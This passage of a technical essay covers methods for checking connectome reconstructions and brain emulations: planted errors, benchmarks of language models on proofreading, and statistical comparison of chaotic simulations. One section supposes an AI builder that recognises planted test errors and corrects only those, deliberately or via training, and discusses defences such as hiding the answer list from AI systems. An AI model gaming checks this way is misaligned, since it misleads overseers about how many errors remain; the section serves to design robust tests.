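The two lists together contain 370 errors, so about 30 remain.

But a much worse map could produce the same counts. Suppose it has 280 easy errors, of which the first reviewer finds 89 percent and the second 82 percent, and 500 hard ones, of which each finds only 10 percent. The reviewers would again find about 300 and 280 errors, with about 210 in common. The estimate would still be 30 remaining errors, but the true number would be 410.

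In general, let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that the two reviewers find a given error. For a large number of errors, the estimate comes out at about

$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{E[a]\,E[b]}{E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}$$

so it is too low whenever the errors that one reviewer tends to miss are also hard for the other. This is the same covariance that makes builders fail together. In the extreme case, two copies of one program both find the same 300 errors, and the formula gives a total of 300, with none remaining. The more blind spots two reviewers share, the more thorough they appear to have been, so the estimate is least reliable where a laboratory most needs it. Reviewers with opposite specialities have the reverse effect. If one mostly finds splits and the other mostly finds merges, few finds overlap and the estimate is too high, which is a safer mistake.

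### Measuring blind spots that reviewers share

Planted errors can show how often two reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose two AI proofreaders each find 150 of 200 planted errors, with 130 on both lists. Together they found 170 and missed 30. If their misses were independent, they would both have missed only 12 or 13. Capture-recapture, applied to the same lists, estimates a total of 173 errors, which implies that about 3 remain. The laboratory therefore also learns that this method greatly underestimates how many errors this pair leaves behind.

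This requires more of the planted errors than the simple calculation does. They have to match the real errors in their mix of easy and hard cases as well as in average difficulty. If two hundred planted errors were all equally difficult, almost any pair of reviewers would look independent.

An error planted in a finished map tests only proofreaders, because builders start from the images, not the map. To test builders, a laboratory could withhold a few good slices from all of them. Each builder would have to infer how the fibres cross the gap, and the withheld slices would show the correct paths. The laboratory could then count how often builders choose the same wrong path in the brain it wants to emulate. This would measure the errors they share at gaps, but not those they share where a stain failed.

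### Artificial splits and merges

A program can easily create artificial errors by cutting a neuron in two or fusing two neighbours, and the location of each error is known exactly. In *Morphological Error Detection in 3D Segmentations*, Rolnick, Meirovitch and colleagues (2017) used fused neighbours to train MergeNet, a network for detecting merge errors. They chose artificial merges because finding enough natural ones by hand was impractical.

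MergeNet uses only the shape of an object, not the microscope images. Its accuracy on artificial merges held out from training was 77 percent when it was trained and tested on the same poor segmentation. After training on two segmentations, it reached 92 percent on the better one. It also found natural merges in another laboratory sample, from rat cortex, but Rolnick and colleagues could not reliably score these because too little of the tissue had expert labels. It even found some real merges in its training data that had been labeled as normal.

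A checker of this kind is useful for redundancy because it uses only the reconstructed shape, so a torn slice or faint membrane can't affect it directly. In one case, it flagged a merge where another program had wrongly left a wide gap in a membrane. But it would probably miss a swapped branch if both resulting neurons looked normal. It can also flag unfamiliar shapes as errors, as it did when it marked a glial cell as a merge because its training examples had included no glia.

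Rolnick and colleagues used MergeNet to compare two segmentations of the rat tissue without a known correct segmentation. It flagged 33 of the 300 largest objects in the first and 15 in the second, which suggests that the second had fewer merge errors. Such a comparison would be less convincing if one of the segmentation programs had used MergeNet or a similar tool to correct its output.

Google's PATHFINDER, a newer reconstruction system, has a built-in shape checker trained on correctly traced axons and on artificial merges of two fragments. In *MoGen*, Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to generate more of these false shapes, and drew a tenth of the checker's false examples from 126 million generated ones. Errors in the finished reconstructions fell by 4.4 percent, from 0.795 to 0.760 per millimetre of axon. Larger shares of generated examples worked less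 well.

How realistic such examples need to be depends on their purpose. *AxonSynth* (2026), a method for tracing axons in light-microscope images, learns entirely from synthetic data and argues that variety matters more than realism. But *CryoLithe* (2025), which deals with images of frozen cells, reports that networks trained on simulated volumes do poorly on messy real data. For training, it may be enough for the synthetic examples to cover everything that occurs in real tissue. To estimate an error rate, a laboratory also needs hard cases to be about as common among its planted errors as among the real ones.

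### Testing people and language models on recorded corrections

Laboratories can test human proofreaders by hiding cases with known answers in their ordinary work. Airports test baggage screeners this way, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. People who don't know which cases are tests will give them their usual attention rather than their best effort. Hidden tests also partly address a problem raised by Huang and colleagues, who trained a network on proofreading decisions for the male fly. They warned that a separate benchmark may not contain the same mix of errors as real proofreading.

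Past corrections are a good source of realistic test cases. FlyWire and the project that mapped the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex both store every edit, so a program can recover the map as it was just before each correction. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) used these records to test whether general-purpose language models could proofread. The models had no special training and saw pictures of the traced objects from three directions, but not the microscope images.

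In one task, the models had to classify an object, for example as a neuron with one cell body or as several neurons fused together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 82 percent in the mouse and GPT-4.1 reached 53 percent in the fly. Guessing would score 20 to 25 percent. In another task, the models had to determine whether two fragments belonged together. The correct pairs were ones that proofreaders had joined, and the false pairs matched a fragment with a different neighbour near the same spot. For merge errors, the models were given either an object that proofreaders later split or the same place in a finished neuron. Brown and colleagues asked each question several times and took the most common answer.

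| Task | Tissue | Best language model (o4-mini) | Small trained network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should these fragments be joined? | fly | 75% | 72% | 84% |
| | mouse | 79% | 67% | 90% |
| Which of two joins is right, if either? | fly | 83% | 72% | 90% |
| | mouse | 85% | 69% | 92% |
| Does this object contain a merge? | fly | 63% | 77% | 74% |
| | mouse | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Which of two objects contains a merge, if either? | fly | 74% | 57% | 84% |
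| | mouse | 70% | 54% | 80% |

People did better than the language models at every task, but they judged only about 50 cases of each kind, so their scores could be off by about ten points. They also missed many merges, which suggests that pictures of shapes often lack the information needed to detect them.

OpenAI's o4-mini rejected many correct joins, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly every join it saw. Two models with opposite biases can be useful together, but a model that accepts everything adds almost no information. Brown and colleagues read o4-mini's reasoning and found mistaken rules of thumb. One was that a large gap between two fragments means they do not belong together, although missing slices often cause such gaps. Asking the same model ten times could not have corrected a rule that it applied every time. Seven written hints raised o4-mini's score on the first task in the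 table from 68 to 79 percent in the mouse, and from 63 to 75 percent in the fly.

Specially trained networks have since done much better. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, June 2026) released more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A single network trained on these decisions, using both shapes and microscope images, matched human accuracy at judging joins and spotting merges. Its confidence was reliable on tissue similar to its training data and less reliable on other tissue, but a measure of how unfamiliar the tissue was could predict where reliability would drop.

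That September, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, tested newer language models on microscope images from the same collection. Without examples, Claude Opus 5 scored 73 percent on mouse splits and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67 percent. Both scored 57 percent on fly merges, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. After training on the collection's expert decisions, Google's much smaller Gemma 4 12B scored 95 percent on splits and 91 percent on merges across all four species. A version trained only on mouse and fly tissue scored 77 percent on human merges, ten points above the best of three specialist networks.

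After a merge is found, someone still has to decide which parts belong to which neuron. Ko, Jeong and Wang (2026) report in *ContactCut* that nobody has shown human-level performance at this step. Their program starts from the location of a known merge and chooses where to cut. Among the cases that every method they compared could handle, its cut left at most a tenth of the object on the wrong side in 42 percent of mouse cases and 43 percent of fly cases.

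Recorded corrections are also an imperfect answer key. Ko and colleagues note that they measure agreement with past edits, not with the verified identity of each neuron. If proofreaders overlooked a merge, the key counts the object as correct, and a program that finds the merge loses a point. The key also includes only errors that somebody found, so a builder that catches 95 percent of them may catch far fewer of the errors that nobody has found yet.

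### The Brain Emulation Challenge

Planted splits and merges test the wiring map, but an emulation also needs the right cell properties and dynamics, and no real brain has a full set of known answers to check those against. *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, describes a plan to supply known answers by using synthetic tissue. An extended version of Netmorph, a program that simulates how neurons grow, produces a virtual circuit. Other software generates the data that a laboratory might collect from it, including electron-microscope images. Entrants receive the data and try to work out the circuit and what it does. The organisers, who know the whole circuit, plan to score each attempt on its structure, its dynamics and its success at the circuit's task, and to make the data sets gradually harder.

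In such a test, a shared mistake would show up even if all the builders agreed with one another. If the organisers gave one type of synapse an unusual speed, every builder that had copied the usual figure from a textbook would get it wrong, and the scores would show it. The organisers could set a similar test with gap junctions, which many models leave out.

Nobody has been able to enter the challenge so far. The Carboncopies Foundation was still approaching the launch in its December 2025 newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). *Challenge Level 1* marks the first data set as not yet available and has question marks in place of the number of electrodes and the length of the recordings. The download links for the second level are also disabled. The foundation has presented a conference poster and lists the project's code under an open licence, but there are no scores because there is no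 data set to work on.

Realism will still be a problem after the launch. The Carboncopies Foundation says some of its assumptions about how neurons represent information are almost certainly wrong or incomplete, and it expects to revise the challenge. The greatest danger is that the organisers and the builders share a wrong assumption. If the synthetic neurons are simple single-voltage units and every builder models neurons that way, all the builders could score perfectly and still fail on real neurons. A failure would be more informative than a success, unless the builder failed only because the synthetic images looked unlike the real tissue the builder had learned from.

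### Whether an AI builder could recognise a planted error

Planted errors can carry incidental clues that make them easier to find. ConnectomeBench2 includes an extra view of each site, taken at an angle. For merges, the angle depends on how proofreaders later split the object, so the view can reveal the answer. Li and colleagues therefore left it out of their merge test, following a warning in the data set's documentation. The original ConnectomeBench may contain a subtler clue, since its correct objects come from finished neurons and its merged objects from unfinished ones. A network trained on such examples could learn to recognise unfinished neurons instead of merges.

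Artificial merges differ from real ones in a more obvious way. If a program fuses two random neighbours, the images will usually show a clear membrane between them. Real merges tend to occur where the membrane is faint, which is why the segmentation program made them. A proofreader who checks the images can see this difference, but MergeNet cannot detect it because it does not take the images as input.

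Human judgement is a poor test of whether synthetic neurons contain clues that they are fake. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that experts could not tell MoGen's generated fragments from real ones. Yet Rieger and colleagues report that some of those fragments contain impossible loops or detached pieces, which a program could learn to look for.

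An AI builder that recognised planted errors could make its work look much better than it was. Suppose it finds 60 percent of real errors, but recognises half of the planted ones and corrects all of those. If it also finds 60 percent of the planted errors it doesn't recognise, it catches 80 percent of the planted errors overall. Out of 1,000 real errors, it finds 600. The laboratory, assuming that the builder caught 80 percent of the real errors too, estimates that there were 750 and that 150 remain, when 400 do. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a builder rewarded in training for finding artificial errors may have learned what they look like. A builder that wanted its map accepted could also do this deliberately, by correcting every error it recognised as a test and leaving the others.

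A laboratory can limit this problem by training a separate program to tell planted errors from real ones. Show it equal numbers of each, and let $\alpha$ be the accuracy of the best possible program at this task. Then the shares of planted and real errors that any proofreader finds, $d_{\text{planted}}$ and $d_{\text{real}}$, satisfy

$$|d_{\text{planted}} - d_{\text{real}}| \le 2\alpha - 1$$

provided that the proofreader has no information that the program lacks. If even the best program is right only 55 percent of the time, the two shares differ by at most 10 percentage points. In the first example, where proofreaders found 75 percent of the planted errors and 600 real ones, they would have found between 65 and 85 percent of the real errors, leaving between about 105 and 325. If the best program is right 80 percent of the time, the shares could differ by 60 points, and the seeding test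 is nearly worthless.

The laboratory can test only how well the programs it has tell planted errors from real ones, and an AI builder may be better at it. The real errors used for comparison are also limited to those that somebody has already found. The laboratory should therefore use the strongest AI system available for this test and plant several kinds of error. Some could be old mistakes, put back where proofreaders had corrected them. Others could imitate errors that every builder missed and that only barcodes or another separate measurement revealed.

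Keeping planted errors secret matters as much as making them realistic. A proofreader who has a copy of the map from before the errors were planted can find every planted error, however realistic, by comparing the two versions. The laboratory should plant the errors before any proofreader receives the map, keep the list of them where no AI system involved in the work can read it, and undo them all before anyone builds the emulation.

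## Comparing running emulations when small differences grow

Once two builders have turned their maps into running models, a laboratory can feed both the same input and compare their activity. In many circuits, two excellent emulations would fail a test of whether each neuron fires at the same moments in both, because tiny differences between them grow very fast.

### Why two correct copies drift apart

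A system is chaotic if small differences in its state grow roughly exponentially. If two runs start out differing by $\delta_0$, as a fraction of the normal range of activity, then after a time $t$ they differ by

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

until the difference is as large as the activity itself. Take a growth rate $\lambda$ of 50 per second, purely for illustration. A rounding difference of $10^{-12}$ then reaches order one after

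$$t = \frac{\ln 10^{12}}{50} \approx 0.55 \text{ seconds}$$

From then on, the spike times in the two runs no longer match. More precise arithmetic hardly helps, because each extra decimal digit postpones the divergence by only 0.046 seconds. Keeping the runs together for one minute would take about 1,300 digits, and computers normally work with about 16.

Separately written programs will almost inevitably have rounding differences. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Two correct programs can therefore get slightly different voltages for the same neuron if they add up its inputs in different orders.

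In the 1990s, Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky explained why networks like those in the cortex should be so sensitive to small differences. In their theory of balanced networks, each neuron receives strong excitation and nearly equal inhibition. Suppose that in a short interval a neuron receives on average 400 excitatory and 400 inhibitory spikes of equal strength, and that it fires if the excitatory spikes outnumber the inhibitory ones by 30. The average surplus is zero, but if the spikes arrive independently, the surplus varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{800} \approx 28$. The neuron therefore fires only when a chance fluctuation pushes it over the threshold, and one extra or missing spike can change when that happens. Its spike then reaches many other neurons that are just as close to their thresholds.

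Spikes in a neural network can look random even if its equations contain no randomness. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* (2011) describes a model whose output neurons follow fixed rules, yet their spike times vary from trial to trial, even without external noise.

Some differences shrink. In a single leaky neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a difference in voltage shrinks to 0.7 percent of its original size within 100 milliseconds if the input is identical and the neuron does not fire. Whether a whole circuit is chaotic depends on its wiring and how active it is, so a laboratory has to measure the growth rate for each emulation.

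### Whether exact spike times matter

In 2010, Michael London and colleagues found that adding one spike to a single neuron in the cortex of living rats detectably increased firing nearby. They concluded that the cortex is very noisy and probably carries most of its information in firing rates rather than exact spike times. If they are right, an emulation could have the wrong spike times and still be faithful.

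Other evidence suggests timing matters at certain moments. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015) examined the cortical layer that receives touch signals from the whiskers. While animals were locating an object, more than 70 percent of the spikes there were tied to the start of a touch. The neurons signalled touch with millisecond precision, and their spike counts varied almost as little as theoretically possible.

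Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, found that activity in a detailed model of rat cortex diverged rapidly, largely because synapses release transmitter unreliably. But weak input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, could briefly overcome the chaos and produce reliable spike times.

A fair comparison should include spike times just after a stimulus, when they ought to match, and use averages at other times. A network's representation of a stimulus may also be steadier than its spikes. In the model in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* (2015), the representation remained stable although individual neurons fired very irregularly.

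### One model on different machines

Several groups have run the same model on different simulators or chips. The versions share the same wiring and equations, so they differ only because of the computing. Two independent builders would also differ in their maps and in the properties they assigned to cells.

Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, simulated the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, using a model with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. They ran the model with NEST, a simulation program for ordinary computers, and on SpiNNaker, a machine made of many small processors. SpiNNaker had to run at a twentieth of real-time speed to avoid losing spikes. Their reference was a version of NEST that calculates spike times precisely instead of rounding them to the nearest time step.

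Van Albada and colleagues compared how often neurons fired, how irregular the gaps between spikes were, and how strongly pairs of neurons were correlated. In each of the model's eight groups of neurons, the distributions were very similar on both systems. To judge the small differences, they reran the reference simulation with new random seeds. This changed the results by about as much as switching systems did.

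This is a useful baseline, but it would be much too lenient for an emulation. The new seeds changed the wiring, which the model draws at random, as well as the starting voltages and the random input. The result therefore shows that SpiNNaker simulates this type of network properly. Two emulations of one person's brain would also have to reproduce the same wiring.

The remaining differences had identifiable causes. NEST solves the equation for the voltage exactly between spikes, while SpiNNaker treats the incoming current as constant during each time step. SpiNNaker also stores numbers less precisely: it recorded a typical synaptic strength of 0.0878 nanoamperes as 0.0869 or 0.0859, which is 1 or 2 percent too low. In tests on single neurons, SpiNNaker's spikes came slightly early, and those from the ordinary version of NEST came slightly late because that version rounds every spike time up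 to the next step.

*Towards a Bio-Inspired Real-Time Neuromorphic Cerebellum* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a model of the cerebellum. Firing rates on the two systems never differed by more than 1.2 spikes per second, but errors in SpiNNaker's arithmetic made the voltages drift apart.

### How comparison exposed programming faults

Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues (*Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, 2018) and Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (*Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, 2018) jointly made the most instructive comparison. They took Eugene Izhikevich's model of 1,000 neurons, in which synapses change with activity, and compared his original C program with a new version for SpiNNaker. They let the C program learn for five simulated hours and saved its synaptic strengths after each hour. Then they switched learning off and ran both versions for 60 seconds from each saved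 state, with the same input.

They summarised each difference as an effect size,

$$d = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average values in the two versions and $\sigma$ is the typical spread between neurons (or pairs of neurons). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Stage of the work | Firing rate | Regularity of spikes | Correlation between neurons |
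|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| After improving the arithmetic | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.07 |
| After correcting threshold detection | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

(The first row covers only the state saved after five hours, while the others are averages over all five states.)

In the early SpiNNaker version, eight neurons occasionally fired 1,000 times a second for several hundred milliseconds. SpiNNaker's number format holds values up to about 65,536, and anything larger wraps round to a negative number. Izhikevich's equation for the voltage $v$ contains the term $0.04v^2$. The voltage should reset at 30 millivolts, but the time steps were so coarse that it could reach 1,700 in the C program. At that voltage, the term is 115,600, which is too large for SpiNNaker's format.

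The format also stored 0.04 as 0.03998, which made spikes slightly late. When the researchers improved the arithmetic in both versions, the firing rates and correlations matched well, but SpiNNaker's spikes became much too regular. This regularity, which a comparison of only rates and correlations would have missed, led them to a mistake in the code that detects when a neuron crosses its threshold.

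After the last correction, the effect sizes were small to medium. Gutzen and colleagues also scored how similar the two versions were in which neurons were correlated with each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were only 0.18 to 0.21, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 when they shuffled the neurons at random. So the two versions had similar amounts of correlation, but largely between different neurons.

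Comparing distributions cannot reveal this kind of error. If an emulation swapped the responses of the light and sound neurons in the toy example, the distribution of firing rates would stay the same. The comparison should therefore match the builders' emulations cell by cell, which is possible because the builders all work from the same scan.

Even so, the low scores are hard to interpret. The 800 excitatory neurons form 319,600 pairs, and 60 seconds of irregular firing may be too little to measure so many correlations accurately. A slightly disturbed copy of the C program might also score well below 1 against the original. Without that copy's score, it is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from SpiNNaker.

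Trensch and colleagues call this kind of comparison "substantiation" instead of validation, because neither version had been checked against a brain. The original program was also an unreliable standard, since it produced about 34 percent fewer of the repeating firing patterns the model was known for after they improved its arithmetic. The researchers acknowledge that comparing the two versions could not show whether delivering spikes only at whole milliseconds caused errors, because both versions did this.

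### Fly models on new chips

Similar studies now cover whole fly brains. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) took the 2024 fly model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which was written for the simulator Brian 2, and moved it to a second simulator, STACS, and then to 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. They stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons with random spikes and compared each neuron's average firing rate over ten trials.

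Brian 2 and STACS gave closely matching firing rates. On Loihi, some neurons fired too fast and a group of very active ones fired too slowly. Wang and colleagues suspected two simplifications. They had capped the strongest connections to save memory, and they had delivered the stimulus through the neurons' synaptic input instead of directly to their voltage. They added each simplification separately to STACS, then both together. Capping the connections made the same neurons fire too fast, changing the input made the active group fire too slowly, and combining the two made STACS match Loihi.

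The caps affected only 1,091 connections, or 0.007 percent of the total, yet they visibly changed the firing of a whole set of neurons. Builders could use the same method to find out why their emulations differ, by transferring one choice at a time from one to the other. But the test covered little of the brain, since only about 0.3 percent of the neurons were active.

*FPGAFly* (Ye, October 2026) describes a simple spiking model of the entire male fly nervous system on a single reprogrammable chip. To fit all 166,700 neurons, Ye had to store each one's state in fewer than the original 41 bits, and tried three formats. In one test, the model received 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and a trained program had to identify each digit from the activity of 554 neurons. With the original 41-bit format, the program got 86.9 percent right.

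| Format | Spikes matched exactly | Average error in firing rate (spikes per second) | Correlation of overall activity | Answers changed | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits, with shared codes | 42.2% | 0.07–0.23 | 0.990–0.9995 | 0 | 86.9% |
| 29 bits | 42.2% | 0.49–1.30 | 0.987–0.999 | 1 | 86.9% |
| 24 bits, simpler | 1.1% | 9.6–18.5 | −0.002–0.405 | 987 | 87.8% |

Matching spikes exactly was a poor measure of quality. The first two formats did equally well on it, although the second produced errors in firing rate about six times as large. Task accuracy was even more misleading, because it was highest with the simpler 24-bit format, which lost 62.6 percent of the spikes and severely distorted the model's activity. Ye had tuned this format for accuracy on 200 training images. A laboratory that judged emulations only by task accuracy might choose the worst one.

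The order of inputs matters in this model because the model rounds or caps a neuron's state after each one. If the cap is 100 and the state is 90, adding 20 and then subtracting 30 gives 70, while subtracting first gives 80. Ye therefore made the chip deliver spikes in a fixed order. In all 2,000 test runs, each a tenth of a second long, the chip's spike counts matched those of a software version.

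Two machines that do the same arithmetic in the same order can produce exactly matching runs, even when the emulation is chaotic. A laboratory could run each builder's emulation on two machines this way, and any mismatch would point to a fault in the hardware or the code. Two builders' emulations start with different numbers, so the laboratory would need to compare them statistically.

### Measuring how much an emulation differs from itself

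Before comparing two emulations, the laboratory should measure how much each one varies between runs. It runs emulation A many times from the same state with the same input, keeping the wiring and cell properties fixed. Between runs, it changes only details that are not part of the brain being copied, such as the last digit of one voltage, the order in which the program adds inputs, or the random numbers that determine whether a synapse releases its transmitter. It then does the same with emulation B.

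Suppose $d$ is the distance between the results of two runs, for example between their lists of firing rates for every neuron. A measure that statisticians call the energy distance subtracts each emulation's variation from the difference between them:

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,E[d(A,B)] - E[d(A,A')] - E[d(B,B')]$$

Here $A$ and $A'$ are separate runs of the first emulation, and $B$ and $B'$ are separate runs of the second. Suppose runs of the first emulation typically differ from each other by 10 units, runs of the second by 12, and a run of the first from a run of the second by 11.5. The value is then $23 - 22 = 1$, so nearly all the difference is ordinary variation between runs. If the typical difference between the two emulations were 20 units instead, the value would be 18. With straight-line distance, the value is zero only if both emulations produce the same distribution of results.

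Because the laboratory has a limited number of runs, chance alone can make the result positive. To check for this, it can randomly relabel the runs as A or B many times, repeating the calculation each time. If the true labels give a larger value than 99 percent of the random relabelings, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Small differences take many runs to detect. Suppose a neuron averages 10 spikes per second in one emulation and 11 in the other, with as much variation as random firing would produce. In a single one-second run of each, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 4.6 spikes, enough to hide the true difference of one. Averaging over 400 runs of each reduces this variation to about 0.23 spikes, so the difference becomes clear.

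Testing every neuron also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 percent threshold, comparing 140,000 neurons would flag about 7,000 even if the emulations were equivalent. The self-comparison provides a baseline for these false alarms. If comparing one batch of A's runs with another flags 7,000 neurons, and comparing A with B flags 9,000, only the extra 2,000 or so need explaining.

With enough runs, statistical tests will detect a difference between almost any two emulations. Gutzen and colleagues found statistically significant differences in nearly every measure they examined, even though the effect sizes were modest. Van Albada and colleagues already knew that their methods differed, so they looked at the size of the differences instead of testing for significance.

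The laboratory should therefore decide in advance how large a difference matters. One way is to plant a known error in a copy of A, such as a branch moved to the wrong neuron, and see how far each measure shifts. If the error changes how the emulation behaves but no measure detects it, the comparison is too insensitive to rely on.

A badly made emulation could pass too easily if its runs varied so much that almost any result fell within its normal range. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest running versions with different time steps and bit precision as a reference. They warn that too long a time step can make neurons fire together artificially, an effect that fades as the step gets shorter. If halving the time step changes average firing rates or correlations by more than tiny disturbances do, the builder has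 a numerical error to fix before anyone compares the emulation with another.

### Stimulating and silencing the same cells

The laboratory should first compare each neuron's firing rate and the correlations between particular pairs of neurons. It should then give both emulations identical input, spike for spike, in a range of situations. Where a strong stimulus overrides the chaos, it can compare spike times as well. Where it can, it should also use the same random numbers for matching synapses in both emulations, so that fewer differences come from chance.

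Similar activity can still come from different wiring. Suppose that, as in the toy example, a faulty emulation gives neuron D its input from neuron B instead of neuron A. If A and B are about equally active, D might fire 10 times a second in both the correct and faulty emulations. But if the laboratory silences A, D's rate might fall to 2 times a second in the correct emulation and stay at 10 in the faulty one.

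The effect on neuron $i$ of silencing neuron $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij} = r_i - r_i^{(j\text{ silenced})}$$

where $r_i$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$. The laboratory would calculate $\Delta_{ij}$ separately in each emulation and ask whether the two values differ by more than the self-difference allows. This matters most after tuning, which in the compass study had hidden large differences in wiring. The comparisons of simulators and chips described above did not include a test of this kind. Zanichelli and colleagues want emulations to face such controlled disturbances as well as tests of whether they predict activity and behave properly in a body.

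Silencing each neuron in turn is practical for a fly. Simulating one second of the sugar test took Wang and colleagues 4.4 seconds with Brian 2 and 0.054 seconds on Loihi, not counting the time needed to record spikes. Silencing all 140,000 neurons one by one for a second each would therefore take about a week with Brian 2 or two hours on Loihi. But neurons can compensate for one another, so some errors would show only when two are silenced at once. Testing all 9.8 billion pairs would take about 17 years on Loihi, so the laboratory would have to choose a sample, perhaps concentrating on places where the builders' maps disagree.

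### Short runs from matched states

Another way to deal with chaos is to compare the emulations before small differences grow large. The laboratory puts both into the same state, runs them briefly, and compares every voltage directly. At the growth rate used earlier, a rounding difference of $10^{-12}$ grows to only about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ in 20 milliseconds. If the emulations already differ by one part in a thousand by then, rounding cannot be the cause.

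The laboratory can compare the emulations only briefly when they differ in substance. At the same growth rate, a 1 percent difference reaches order one in about 0.09 seconds. The laboratory would therefore need many short runs from different states, including sleep, rest and strong stimulation, to exercise most of the circuit. A connection that matters only when a certain neuron is active has no effect in a run where that neuron stays silent.

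Matching the states can be difficult. Trensch and colleagues could copy synaptic strengths from one version to the other because both used the same equations. But if one builder gives each neuron a single voltage and another divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, their states cannot be translated exactly. The laboratory could instead drive both emulations with the same strong input until the effects of their starting states fade, but this works only in circuits where the input dominates.

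### When learning makes differences permanent

In an emulation that learns, small timing differences can change the strengths of synapses. Izhikevich's model strengthens an excitatory synapse if the sending neuron fires before the receiving one, and weakens it if the sending neuron fires after. For two spikes 5 milliseconds apart, the strength rises by 0.078 or falls by 0.093, compared with a starting value of 6. If chaos reverses the order of two spikes in one run, that synapse changes in opposite directions in the two runs. Some of these changes will cancel out over time, but others may alter later activity and cause further changes.

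Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018) report in *Reproducing Polychronization* that this model's results depend heavily on program details that publications often leave out. Gutzen and colleagues note that Pauli's team found the model can settle into either of two distinctly different patterns of activity, so they saved five states from a single learning run instead of comparing separate runs.

A difference in how two learning emulations end up is therefore weak evidence of an error. Suppose each has a 70 percent chance of settling into the first pattern and a 30 percent chance of settling into the second. Even if both are perfect copies, they will end up in different patterns 42 percent of the time. The laboratory would have to run many copies of each and compare the proportions. If 70 of 100 copies of A and 68 of 100 copies of B settle into the first pattern, there is no sign of a problem,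 but a result of 70 and 40 would be hard to attribute to chance.

Running many copies of a human emulation for long periods would raise ethical problems, since each copy might be a person. Comparisons with learning switched off avoid some of these problems but leave the learning rules untested. Linssen and Koene recommend giving an emulated person the first set of tests straight after the emulation starts, because life as an emulation may itself change the person's personality and goals.

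### Rare behaviour, memories and shared errors

A behaviour that appears in only one situation in 10,000 will be absent from a random set of 1,000 test situations 90 percent of the time. Two emulations could match on all 1,000 and still react differently to a serious emergency, for example. Choosing unusual situations to test would help, but only with those that somebody thought of.

Long-term memories are difficult to compare for a similar reason. A memory of one afternoon may have no visible effect on activity until something prompts it, so two emulations could have nearly identical rates and correlations even if one had lost it. Linssen and Koene propose testing specific personal memories, along with reasoning, language, movement and other abilities. They consider a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient.

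With two emulations, researchers can check memories of events that nobody else witnessed. If both independently report the same unusual detail, such as the name of a childhood friend's dog, it is very unlikely that both made it up. Agreement on an ordinary detail, such as candles on a birthday cake, is much weaker evidence, since both could have filled it in from general knowledge. If neither can answer, the original person may have forgotten, or both builders may have lost the same connections.

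Even the silencing tests may not reveal errors that both emulations share, such as missing gap junctions. To detect them, the laboratory would have to compare each emulation with recordings from the living brain, using the brain's trial-to-trial variation as the baseline.

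## Settling disagreements between reconstructions

When two emulations behave differently, it is usually because their maps differ or because their builders assigned different properties to the cells. Settling the disagreement means working out which builder was right, or showing that the data are insufficient to tell. Connectomics teams have long corrected errors in single maps. Reconciling two complete reconstructions of one brain would be new, but most of the steps would be familiar.

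### One disputed connection

Suppose one builder's map shows neuron D receiving twelve synapses from neuron A, and another's shows the same twelve coming from neuron B. A program can trace the branch that makes these synapses back toward the cell bodies until it reaches the point where one builder joined it to A and the other joined it to B. The source of all twelve synapses depends on which join is correct.

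Some disputes disappear at this stage because they come from the threshold for counting a connection. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the FlyWire paper, counts two neurons as connected in its main analyses only if they share at least five synapses, while a companion study of the optic lobes used a threshold of two. If one builder finds four synapses between two neurons and another finds six, a threshold of five turns a small difference in counts into a disagreement about whether the connection exists.

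Next, someone examines the original images around the join, because the builders may have worked from altered ones. For the hemibrain, Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, 2020) trained a network to make images look like those from the slabs that had labelled examples, until a second network could not distinguish the two. This improved the segmentation, but a membrane that looks clear in an altered image may be doubtful in the original.

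The adjudicator should also check how the images were aligned. The hemibrain team cut its sample into slabs 20 micrometres thick, lost about 30 nanometres of tissue at each cut, and stitched the images together by computer. The thinnest fly fibres are only 15 nanometres across, so a small misalignment at a seam can join one fibre to its neighbour. If shifting the images by a plausible amount changes the answer, the dispute is about alignment, and other disputes along the same seam may have the same cause.

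New annotators then trace the fibre without seeing either builder's answer. Some should start from D's side and others from the cell bodies. The laboratory should mix in places where the builders agreed, so the annotators cannot tell which cases are disputed.

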